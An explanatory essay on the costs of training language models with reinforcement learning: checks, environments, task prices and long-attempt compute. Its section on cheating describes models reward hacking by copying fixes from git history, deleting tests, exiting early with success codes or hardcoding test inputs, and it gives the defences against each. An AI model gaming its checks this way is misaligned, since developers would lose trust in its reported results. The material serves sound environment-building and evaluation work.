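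Checks were about equally cheap in both projects, so their cost can't explain why R1-Zero gained so much more than Tulu 3. R1-Zero had a far larger base model, harder problems and about 50 times as many attempts as the smaller Tulu model. Guo and colleagues credit hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power with drawing out abilities the model already had from pre-training. Its starting score of 15.6% supports this, since a model at that level averages 2.5 right answers in 16 attempts, which is plenty to learn from.

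### Why competition problems came first

Mathematics and programming contests suit this method well. Their organisers have already written the problems and worked out the answers, so M, the cost of making a task, is close to zero. The whole task also fits in the prompt. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens each, and the model only had to write an answer, so nobody needed to build an environment.

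Programming took more preparation because contest sites don't publish all their tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder, and had an earlier language model write programs that generate test inputs. It then ran contestants' old submissions on the tests, discarding any test that a correct submission failed and keeping those that caught mistakes in incorrect ones. This filtering depended on an archive of human attempts, which few other kinds of work have.

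Even these short programs took long enough to test that DeepSeek scheduled the tests to overlap with other parts of the training, so that the GPUs wouldn't be idle.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine. A proof may be as short as a calculation and require the same knowledge, but it has no final number to compare with an answer key. A developer can get around this by having the model write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check them line by line.

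### DeepSeek-R1 on software engineering

R1 is close to a natural experiment on how slow checks affect training. DeepSeek built it from the same pre-trained model as its general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on short problems but very little on software engineering. Guo and colleagues report that they did so little because long evaluation times would have made the training inefficient, and that R1 therefore showed no "huge improvement" over V3 on software engineering tests.

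| Test | V3 | R1 | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 67% |
| Chinese national mathematics olympiad 2024 | 43.2% | 78.8% | 63% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 47% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 2,029 | n/a |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 12% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing in several languages) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 7% |

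Four of the six tests involve writing code, and R1 improved greatly on short programs but only slightly on changes to existing software. The difference between mathematics and programming therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

A slow check can hold up training. DeepSeek's 198-hour training run for R1-Zero had about 650 rounds of 8,192 attempts, so each round took about 18 minutes. If every attempt had needed ten minutes of software tests, 1,000 machines would have taken 82 minutes to test each round. If the GPUs had to wait for the tests, the run would have lasted 45 days instead of eight. At 5 cents per machine-hour, the tests would have cost about $44,000, while the idle GPUs would have cost around $900,000.

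The comparison between V3 and R1 is still imperfect because R1 got some training in software engineering. Its reinforcement learning data included about 8,000 bug-fixing problems, with tests, from the code-hosting site GitHub, and its written examples covered program repair and web development. Those examples may explain most of its score on Aider, which rose from 25.6% to 44.8% between two intermediate versions when DeepSeek added them along with other supervised data.

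R1-Zero, which had no written examples to imitate, scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as V3, but nearly twice as high as V3 on AIME. This fits DeepSeek's explanation better than R1's results do. R1-Zero scored only 12.2% on Aider, far below V3, but this may partly reflect its difficulty following format instructions, since Aider requires edits in a set format.

Besides taking longer to check, a repair depends on code spread across many files, whereas a contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, so long reasoning may help less with repairs. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek ran every model through Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps for finding and repairing a fault, so the scores are weak evidence of how R1 would have handled a long task on its own. The procedure probably affects scores a lot, since GPT-4o solved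 38.8% of the problems this way, about twice its result in OpenAI's test.

In DeepSeek's tests, Anthropic's October 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat R1 on SWE-bench Verified, with 50.8%, but solved only 16% of the AIME problems and had a Codeforces rating of 717. A model can evidently be good at repairing software without being good at contest problems. DeepSeek's explanation for R1 is plausible, but the company would have needed to train a second R1 with extensive software engineering practice to confirm it.

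For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek made coding by agents one of six specialist domains. It trained a separate model in each domain with large-scale reinforcement learning, then used these models to produce training data for the final model. DeepSeek rewarded agent tasks automatically based on the outcome, and generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for them. Post-training used more than a tenth as much computing as pre-training.

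For the next model, DeepSeek also worked directly on reducing the waiting time. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that loads software environments quickly, so attempts don't have to wait, and resumes interrupted training steps without repeating the model's earlier actions. V4 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Its Codeforces rating also rose, to 3,206 according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. V4 differs from R1 in too many ways to credit the faster system alone for these results, but engineering and money could clearly reduce the delay caused by slow checks.

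### Tasks without a reliable check

Some tasks, such as writing a good story or a tactful email, have no answer key. For tasks without a reliable signal, Guo and colleagues say they used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps".

R1's last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the final 400. R1-Zero's run on checkable problems was 26 times as long as those 400 steps. The helpfulness reward was cheap because DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 instead of paid raters to compare answers. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, with the two answers in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs where the judgments showed a clear difference.

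This phase was short because the reward model was unreliable. When DeepSeek trained for longer against the reward model, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces fell. In the cost formula, J stayed low but L, the amount learned from each result, became negative.

The short phase seems to have been enough to change how R1 answered. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better, rose from 62.1% to 87.6% over the last stage. Cheap preference judgments can apparently improve a model's answers within a few hundred steps, which fits what OpenAI found with InstructGPT. But DeepSeek had trained R1 for something close to an AI judge's approval, so the rise is weaker evidence that people found the answers more useful.

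### Quick checks and slow checks

Talk isn't always cheap to score, and action isn't always expensive. Both kinds of task include some that a developer can check at once and some that take hours, years or an expert:

| | Quick to check | Slow or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The answer to a sum; whether a reply follows a format | A written proof; every factual claim in an essay |
| Actions | Winning a game; making a web page load | Repairing a large program; testing whether a diet improves health |

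In their survey, Masud and colleagues distinguish software tasks by how expensive the results are to check. Writing a program from a description has a "cheap oracle", meaning an inexpensive check can decide whether the result is right. Resolving an issue in an existing repository has an "expensive oracle". Running the code is the most faithful check in both cases, but testing a whole repository is expensive, so some developers use substitutes. One system in the survey, SWE-RL, rewards a repair for resembling the one that human programmers made. This avoids running the code, but a correct repair can look quite different from the human one, and a wrong repair can look almost identical to it. Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main reward when they are cheap. When tests are expensive, they recommend using them selectively, with substitutes helping to choose which attempts to test.

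The researcher Jason Wei made a broader claim in the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
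- Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

Contest mathematics has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, though Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score. Repairs to a large program are usually slow to check, and they often fall short on the fourth property too, because tests can miss faults.

As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weak support because, as Wei also notes, tests that are hard to mark rarely become popular benchmarks. The solved benchmarks would therefore be easy to verify whether or not the law were true. The comparison between V3 and R1 is better evidence because the two models share their pre-training, though it covers only a few kinds of task.

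A developer can also make checking faster by doing some work beforehand. In Wei's example, code that is tedious to read and judge becomes quick to check once somebody has written tests that cover it well.

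## Building an environment and a grader for a long task

Good tests make a software repair quick to check, but the model also needs somewhere to make the repair. To train a model on long tasks, a developer has to build an environment and fill it with tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader. In 2026, Barber and Denain of the research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies about how they do this and what it costs. Most of the trade is private, so the prices are insiders' rough figures.

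### One software repair, step by step

Take an invented example. An open-source program for online shops allows refunds for 30 days, but a customer complains that it rejects requests on day 30. The cause is a line that reads `if days < 30:` where it should read `if days <= 30:`. A programmer repaired it long ago, and GitHub still holds both the complaint (an *issue*) and the accepted change (a *pull request*). Turning this record into a training task takes seven steps:

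1. Fix the starting state. The developer copies the program's repository, which holds the code and the history of every change, and resets it to the version just before the repair.
2. Package the software. The old version needs the right release of its programming language and of every library it uses. The developer installs all of this in a container, a sealed package that starts up the same way on any machine. A language model can write the installation recipe after reading the repository's own set-up files.
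3. Write the instruction. The customer's complaint may be too vague, while the tests may expect a particular function name. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes adding the missing requirements so that the instruction matches the tests. For another coding model, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewriting the descriptions altogether.
4. Write the tests. At least one must fail before the repair and pass after it, such as a refund request on day 30. Others must pass both times, to catch repairs that break something else. Here, the program should still accept a request on day 5 and reject one on day 31. The model never sees these tests.
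5. Confirm that a solution exists. The developer runs the tests on the starting version, applies the programmer's repair and runs them again. A quick look at the logs isn't enough, because the KAT-Coder team found that it can approve environments in which the intended tests never ran. If there is no existing repair, a second person can try the task with only the instruction to go on.
6. Calibrate the difficulty. The developer has a model attempt the task many times. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.
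7. Close the shortcuts. The developer removes anything that gives away the answer, stops the model from editing the tests, and reads successful attempts to see whether any of them cheated. Each fix can mean going back to an earlier step.

A person could repair the refund bug in minutes. Building a task that takes several hours involves the same steps, but the repair touches more files, the tests have to cover more behaviour, and the model has more time to find a way around them. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments now often include the other tools engineers use, such as a tracker for assigning work.

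### An office task on a copied website

Suppose the task is to book the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates. Training on the real website would be impractical because thousands of attempts would make thousands of real bookings, prices would change between attempts, and some companies block AI agents. Environment companies therefore build copies. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that these companies hire overseas developers to recreate the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

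The starting state is a database of invented listings, prices and users, which the developer restores before every attempt. The model receives each page as a screenshot or structured text, and responds by clicking and typing. Afterwards, a program can check that the database has exactly one new booking, for the right flat and dates, and no other changes.

Somebody who knows the work has to invent the tasks, because there is no archive of past bug reports and fixes to draw on. Kourabi and Patel report that finance professionals help to define financial tasks, doctors medical ones and lawyers legal ones. But a single copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a software environment often has only one.

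The copy itself can be faulty. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that a model writes the site with little human review. If the booking button doesn't work, every attempt fails. If it works only after a second click, the model being trained learns to click twice, which is useless on the real site.

Even a perfect copy of an office program lacks the emails, half-finished files and decisions found in a real office. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, describes Ooak, a Paris company that licenses such records from about 70 organisations and rebuilds their workflows as environments. The records can also show outcomes. For example, an inventory order may link to a delivery record that shows whether the goods reached the warehouse. Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million per licence.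 It replaces people's names consistently across all the files, has staff check for personal details, and needs the supplier's approval before it shares anything with an AI developer.

### The price of 1,000 tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. Some especially complex software tasks cost $20,000, but this is rare. For a website copy, Kourabi and Patel give a typical price of about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program. If each copy supports 250 tasks, 1,000 tasks need four copies:

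| Kind of task | Four copies | 1,000 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | None | $200,000–$2 million | $200,000–$2 million |
| Office task, simple copies | $80,000 | $200,000–$2 million | $280,000–$2.08 million |
| Office task, faithful copies | $1.2 million | $200,000–$2 million | $1.4–$3.2 million |
| Rare, very complex software task | None | $20 million | $20 million |

Two founders said that a buyer who wants sole use of a task pays four to five times as much. If the usual range is for shared tasks, 1,000 exclusive software repair tasks would cost between $800,000 and $10 million.

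The $33,300 that paid for 50,000 comparisons in the earlier budget would buy between 17 and 167 tasks. Reusing each task narrows the difference, as the M/n term in the cost formula implies. Over 64 attempts, a task adds $3 to $31 to the cost of each, compared with 3.3 cents per attempt for the summariser's comparisons. Using the task again in later training runs, or for later models, reduces this further. Cheap tasks can also waste the money a developer spends on computing, which the environment company Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task.

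Total spending is harder to estimate. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

More recent figures come from sellers. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate, which sells finance environments and has nine employees, had reached annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures by October 2026. By December, Ooak, with about 30 employees, had passed $100 million in annualised revenue. That figure extrapolates from two months of sales, so it shows how fast demand grew, not what customers spent over a year. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an estimate that the six largest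 Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but this includes much more than environments.

### How models cheat

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A builder could easily get this wrong in the refund task. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), builders usually copy the whole repository and reset it to the version before the repair. The reset changes the files, but the stored history can still contain later versions, including the repaired one. A model that looks up these *future commits* can copy the repair without understanding the fault.

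*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that used a single command, `git show`, to retrieve the fix for a bug in the web framework Django from the repository's history. On other tasks, models copied working code from a leftover build folder or a second copy of the source. The researchers then removed the revealing history, the leftover files and the extra copies, and restored protected test files so that changes to them couldn't affect the score.

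Some cheats target the grader instead. A model can delete the tests, make the program exit early with a success code, or write code that recognises the test's input. In the refund task, it could add code that approves the specific order used in the test and leave the rule unchanged.

A rare cheat can have a large effect on training. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 64 times. It fails honestly 63 times and gets full marks once, by copying the repair from the history. The average reward is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the textbook formula gives the cheating attempt a push of +0.984 and each honest one a push of −0.016. If ten honest attempts had also succeeded, the cheat would have been one of 11 attempts with a positive push. Leaks therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where few honest attempts succeed.

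Closing the gaps in a grader takes many rounds because a stricter grader can reject good work. If a wrong repair passes, the builder might add a test for the exact error message, but that test would fail a correct repair whose message is worded differently. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition checks for both mistakes. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the original and checks whether the grader rejects it. Cognition's own coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. Reviewers can send the task back at any stage, and most tasks go back several times.

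Problems can remain even in widely used tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a leading test of agents' computer skills, were revised after outside users reviewed them.

Separating the grader from the model's workspace can stop a model from raising its score by tampering with the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, examined 2,912 attempts by 14 models and found that 38 (1.3%) had tried to exploit the test. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the real grader used its own clean copy of the source and checking code. Eight attempts did earn some credit, though generally not much, and the researchers set it to zero. If eight in 2,912 attempts earn credit this way, a batch of 64 has about a 16% chance of containing a rewarded exploit. Training on that batch could make the exploit more common,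 whereas in a test, researchers only have to detect it and correct the score.

### Mining public repositories

The cheapest way to get realistic software tasks is to automate the first five steps and apply them to public code. Kourabi and Patel describe one such project, SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories. It kept those that programmers had accepted, that came with a good description of the problem, and that added or changed tests. A language model then wrote the installation recipes, and a program ran the tests before and after each repair. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original pull requests.

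A low yield is tolerable when each rejected candidate takes only some computing. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes producing about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages by mining pull requests and adding faults to existing environments. At $200 each, that many tasks would cost $160 million. The Qwen team trained a separate model to build better environments and filtered out graders that didn't work.

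But the filters favour well-described changes that came with tests, so they exclude much of what programmers do. *SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that collections of repairs contain too little practice in planning a whole system and keeping its parts consistent. Public repairs may also be in the model's pre-training data, so it can remember an answer instead of working it out. Private code avoids this, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups just for their repositories.

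### Scoring resemblance to the human repair

Most of the rejected pull requests still contain a problem and a programmer's solution. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such records without running any code. They gathered 24 million accepted pull requests, kept 11 million (46%) after filtering, and selected bug fixes from these for training. The model received the bug report and the relevant files, and wrote a change. A standard text-matching program compared the model's change with the programmer's and returned a score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model's answer was in the wrong format.

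The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. If the refund task compared only the corrected line, two possible answers would score as follows:

| Model's line | Effect | Similarity to `if days <= 30:` |
|---|---|---|
| `if days == 30:` | Wrong: accepts requests only on day 30 | 0.93 |
| `if not days > 30:` | Correct | 0.77 |

The wrong answer gets the higher reward, though partial resemblance can be more informative when changes are longer. A stricter version that rewarded only exact matches worked worse because the model hardly ever earned the reward.

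Training ran for 1,600 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or 819,200 attempts in all. Running ten minutes of tests on each attempt would have cost only about $6,800 at 5 cents per machine-hour. Not having to build tasks saved more. Filling every step without repeating a problem would have required 51,200 tasks, which would have cost $10.2 million at $200 each.

The trained model, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 42.0% of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. But it wrote 500 repairs for each problem, and the team chose one partly by running tests that the model had also written. The team therefore ran code when using the model instead of when training it. With only 20 repairs per problem, the model solved 33.6%.

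In a simpler comparison, each model got the right files and a single try. The original Llama repaired 5.4% of the faults, mainly because it seldom got the format right. A version trained to imitate worked examples repaired 29.6%, and the SWE-RL version repaired 34.8%. Resemblance to human repairs is evidently a useful reward, though the gain over imitation was modest. But a model can't learn to carry out a long task this way, because it never searches the repository, runs a test or recovers from a mistake during training. Wei and colleagues planned to add those abilities later by letting the model interact with the code.

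### Tasks written by models

A language model can also create the fault. SWE-smith, another project described by Kourabi and Patel, starts with a working program and breaks it. A model introduces a subtle error or undoes an old repair, or a simple program flips a condition or deletes a loop. The broken program becomes a task if at least one existing test now fails. This method needs no historical record of a repair, and the original code is a known solution.

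One working environment can produce many such tasks, but planted faults may be easier to find than the ones real programmers miss. To make planted faults harder to find, *SWE-Hub* uses an agent that places the cause of a fault away from its symptoms. It also generates tasks that require building software from scratch, to provide the practice in planning that repair tasks don't. Kourabi and Patel suggest that developers probably combine mined and planted faults in the same repositories.

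For tasks that combine several tools, *CrossEnv* (2026) reports that constructing a candidate takes about 4,000 tokens on average, once a large pool of environments allows enough reuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. Even with a model this expensive, a candidate would cost at most 16 cents, which is less than a thousandth of the lowest usual price for a task.

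The CrossEnv researchers checked 100 tasks, and the reference solution worked on all of them. On smaller samples, they confirmed that resetting the environment gave the same result, and that skipping a required action lost marks but looking things up in a different order did not. These checks show that the tasks are solvable and that the graders work in those respects, but not that anyone would want the tasks done, which is part of what a buyer pays a human expert to judge.

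### Model judges with rubrics

A developer can grade qualities that tests can't measure, such as whether a report is clear or code is easy to maintain, by writing a rubric and having a language model check the work against it. Starace and colleagues used this method on research papers. The checking is relatively cheap, but people still write most rubrics.

Lu and colleagues say this takes so long because a rubric has to rank correct solutions by quality, whereas a test only separates right from wrong. The rubric's author must decide which requirements are essential and how much each of the others counts. To check the rubric, the author also writes four solutions meant to get different scores between 0 and 100%. Experienced open-source programmers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, Cognition's test. At $100 an hour, that is more than $4,000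 per task and $600,000 in total. The usual price range of $200 to $2,000 would pay for 2 to 20 hours at the same rate.

A test that companies use to compare models justifies more care than one training task among thousands. But a model is more likely to exploit a rubric's flaws during training, because it gets many chances to find what the judge overlooks, as happened with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward.

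### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. About half were not good enough to merge into the project, even after an adjustment for inconsistency between reviewers. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what the models could have achieved.

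FrontierCode tries to grade code changes as a maintainer would. Some requirements are *blockers*, and a change that misses any of them scores zero. The others add to the score according to their weight. Besides running its own tests, the grader runs the model's tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail. It also checks that the change doesn't touch unrelated files, and a language model judges the style. If a correct solution uses an unexpected function name, another model adapts the tests.

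In one task, a model had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, and the maintainer had made this problem a blocker.

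Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a fault everywhere it occurs even when the instruction mentions only one place. In the refund example, the same faulty line might also appear in the code for phone orders. A model that fixed only the website's code would pass tests written for the website, but a maintainer would send the change back.

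The human repair isn't always a good standard either. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers often found subtle problems in the originals, and in one case an agent discovered a security flaw. A reward for resembling the accepted change, like SWE-RL's, would have taught a model to reproduce such mistakes.

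Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. The score is not the share of a model's changes that maintainers would merge. Acceptable changes can lose marks for style, so the share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score.

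FrontierCode's graders are still programs and models that check for objections maintainers thought of in advance. Cognition says that models struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. Some of those consequences appear only months later, when another programmer tries to build on the code, so a grader that runs at the end of an attempt can't detect them.

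## Running the attempts: time and computing cost

A developer builds a task once but pays to run every attempt at it. On a long task, this running cost (R in the cost formula) can exceed the total cost of judging.

### Why long attempts are slow

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so a second processor can't write the end of an attempt while the first writes the beginning. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token chat answer takes ten seconds and a 500,000-token attempt takes 2.8 hours.

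Besides the time it spends writing, the model has to wait whenever it runs a command, and a large set of software tests can take many minutes. Its context also grows during the attempt, because it includes every earlier command and its output. Processors store intermediate results for all this text in a cache, which can reach tens of gigabytes on long attempts and limits how many attempts fit on one machine.

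Waiting for other attempts wastes even more time. In a *synchronous* system, the developer updates the weights only when every attempt in the batch has finished. Suppose eight machines run one attempt each, and the attempts take 10, 12, 15, 15, 18, 20, 30 and 120 minutes:

time used = 240 machine-minutes

time reserved = 8 × 120 = 960 machine-minutes

A single slow attempt leaves the machines idle 75% of the time. If each machine could start another attempt as soon as it finished one, the machines could run about 32 attempts in the same two hours instead of eight.

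Attempts in real training batches vary widely in length. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training at the Chinese company Meituan, where the longest 1% of attempts were more than ten times as long as the median. It reports that generating attempts took 50–80% of the time in each training step. Adding processors doesn't shorten the longest attempts, because memory speed limits how fast a model can write. Cutting those attempts off would save time, but Hu and colleagues argue that they are often the most valuable for training.

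### Two estimates of the cost per task

Mechanize published its estimate of $2,400 of computing per task in August 2025. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the price of output from the model Grok 4:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

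Erdil and colleagues forecast the attempt length. They estimated an average of about 20,000 tokens for SWE-bench Verified and 100,000 for the harder training tasks of the time, then assumed fivefold growth over the next year. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 for five runs, which matches their estimate of about $500 for 2025.

Mechanize also says that DeepSeek-R1's training used 64 attempts per task, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number as 16. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers only when measuring the model's scores on some tests. The company's earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), did use 64 in training, so Mechanize may have confused the two papers. With 16 attempts, the estimate falls to $120 per run, or $600 for five runs.

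Still, 64 attempts is a reasonable number for hard tasks. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, 16 attempts have only a 28% chance of including a success, compared with 73% for 64.

The price is harder to judge. Mechanize treats the $15 as an opportunity cost, since a company could sell the same computing to customers. That makes sense if customers would buy all of it. Otherwise the cost is lower, because the list price includes a profit. But the estimate also leaves out the cost of updating the weights and of the machines that run the tools. If generating attempts takes 50–80% of a training step and the rest uses equally expensive processors, the $480 becomes $600 to $960.

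Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated a cost of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software engineering task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts over five runs fall within his range for the number of attempts, so the two estimates differ mainly in the price per attempt. At Mechanize's price per token, $1 buys only about 67,000 tokens.

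A commenter on Redwood's blog replied that Greenblatt's figure was "too low by an oom or two" (a factor of 10 to 100). The commenter expected about 100 training steps with 100 attempts each, or 10,000 attempts. But that total appears to count every attempt in a training run, which normally covers many tasks. At 64 attempts per task, 10,000 attempts would be enough for about 156 tasks. The reply therefore gives little reason to raise the estimate for a single task.

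| Estimate | Attempts per task | Cost per attempt | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, one run | 64 | $7.50 | $480 |
| Mechanize, five runs | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Mechanize, five runs with DeepSeek-R1's group size | 80 | $7.50 | $600 |
| Greenblatt | 100–1,000 | $0.10–$1 | $10–$1,000 |
| Reply, if all 10,000 attempts were at one task | 10,000 | $0.10–$1 | $1,000–$10,000 |

A 500-token chat answer costs 0.75 cents at Mechanize's price, a thousandth as much as the long attempt. Generating the two answers in a comparison costs 1.5 cents, and the rater in the earlier budget cost 67 cents, about 45 times as much. For a long software task, running the attempt costs far more than judging it, at $7.50 for the attempt and less than a cent for ten minutes of automatic tests.

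### Training on tasks that take 12 hours

Time is also an obstacle, because each training step depends on the weights from the one before. If every step took 12 hours, 100 steps would take 50 days, however many machines the developer had. At that pace, the roughly 650 rounds of attempts in R1-Zero's training would take about 325 days.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (*KLong*, February 2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights to rebuild the experiments in machine-learning papers, the task that PaperBench tests. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, and they judged reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible.

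They began with imitation. An automated system collected papers and wrote rubrics for them, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced thousands of attempts. The team filtered these for quality, using scores from a judge model. The attempts were too long for the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the team split them into pieces:

1. Every piece begins with the task description and the part of the attempt where the model reads the paper.
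2. A later stretch of the attempt follows, cut to fit the window.
3. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so the model sees how one stretch leads into the next.

This raised the average number of turns (steps in which the model writes something or runs a command) from 115 to 733, and the average running time from 1.5 to 8.9 hours. The score on PaperBench rose from 38.6 to 55.9.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a time limit of two hours, then four, then six. When time ran out, the system stopped the attempt, and a judge model scored the code against the paper's rubric. These attempts also went into training as overlapping pieces. The score reached 57.3 with the two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six.

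Gradually lengthening the limits made reinforcement learning practical, but imitation produced 17.3 of the 24 points gained. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model KLong imitated, scored higher, at 69.8. The later stages also built on the earlier ones, so the extra training may explain some of the gain that Liu and colleagues credit to longer limits.

Improvements elsewhere were smaller. Reinforcement learning raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 62.8%. On the harder part of Terminal-Bench, the model solved eight of 48 tasks instead of seven, which could easily be chance.

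The time limits caused a new delay. Most attempts started and ended together, so thousands of requests reached the judge model at once, and the machines that generate attempts sat idle. The team used the waiting time to begin attempts for the next round, and carried over any that were still unfinished.

### Keeping the machines busy

In *asynchronous* training, some machines generate attempts continuously while others update the weights with whichever attempts have finished, so an update does not have to wait for a whole batch. In the eight-machine example, seven machines would move on to new attempts while the eighth finished its two-hour attempt, which would go into a later update.

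Some attempts are still unfinished when new weights are ready, and it is hard to decide what to do with them. Discarding them is simple, but it removes mostly long attempts, so the model ends up training mainly on short ones.

A *partial rollout* avoids this waste. The system pauses the unfinished attempt and resumes it with the new weights (*KnitTrans*, 2026). AReaL, which appeared in 2025, works this way. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it interrupts the writing, discards the cached results, recomputes them with the new weights and continues. *Relax* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL. But recomputing the cache takes longer as the context grows, and a single attempt can contain text from several versions of the model.

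Meituan's system, DORA, keeps old versions of the model running instead. Each attempt finishes with the weights it started with, while new attempts use the latest ones. As the number of attempts using an old version falls, the system gives that version's processors to newer versions and moves the remaining attempts, along with their caches, to other machines.

| Training with DORA | Compared with | Speed-up |
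|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-weight model, whole process | Synchronous training | Up to 2.12 times |
| Same model, whole process | Partial rollouts | Up to 1.17 times |
| Same model, generating attempts only | Synchronous training | Up to 8.2 times |
| Production model, mathematics and reasoning with tools, attempts only | Synchronous training | 3.6 times |
| Production model, agent tasks, attempts only | Synchronous training | Up to 6.2 times |

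A training step speeds up much less than the attempts do because updating the weights still takes time. If generating attempts takes 60% of a step, making it 8.2 times as fast cuts the step to 0.4 + 0.6/8.2, or 47%, of its original time, a speed-up of 2.1 times.

These are developers' measurements of their own systems, and most of Meituan's comparisons use its own versions of the older methods. In a comparison with Slime, a public training system, DORA processed 2.6 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training and 1.76 times as many as partial rollouts. The larger gains on agent tasks fit the explanation that longer, more uneven attempts leave more idle time to recover.

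Each attempt also needs its own *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment where the model's commands can't affect anything else. Alibaba's Qwen team reported running 20,000 environments in parallel to train Qwen3-Coder in 2025, and the system behind KLong supports more than 10,000. At the 5 cents per machine-hour assumed earlier, 20,000 sandboxes cost $1,000 an hour. The sandbox for a 12-hour attempt would cost only 60 cents. But if the task involves running experiments on a $2-an-hour GPU throughout, the GPU adds $24, over three times Mechanize's estimate for the tokens.

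When thousands of sandboxes are running, some will fail. If 1% crash each hour, about 11% of 12-hour attempts will hit a crash. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another language model, warns that a crashed container or file-system error can give a good attempt a low score. The developers filter out such attempts so that training doesn't penalise the model for machine failures.

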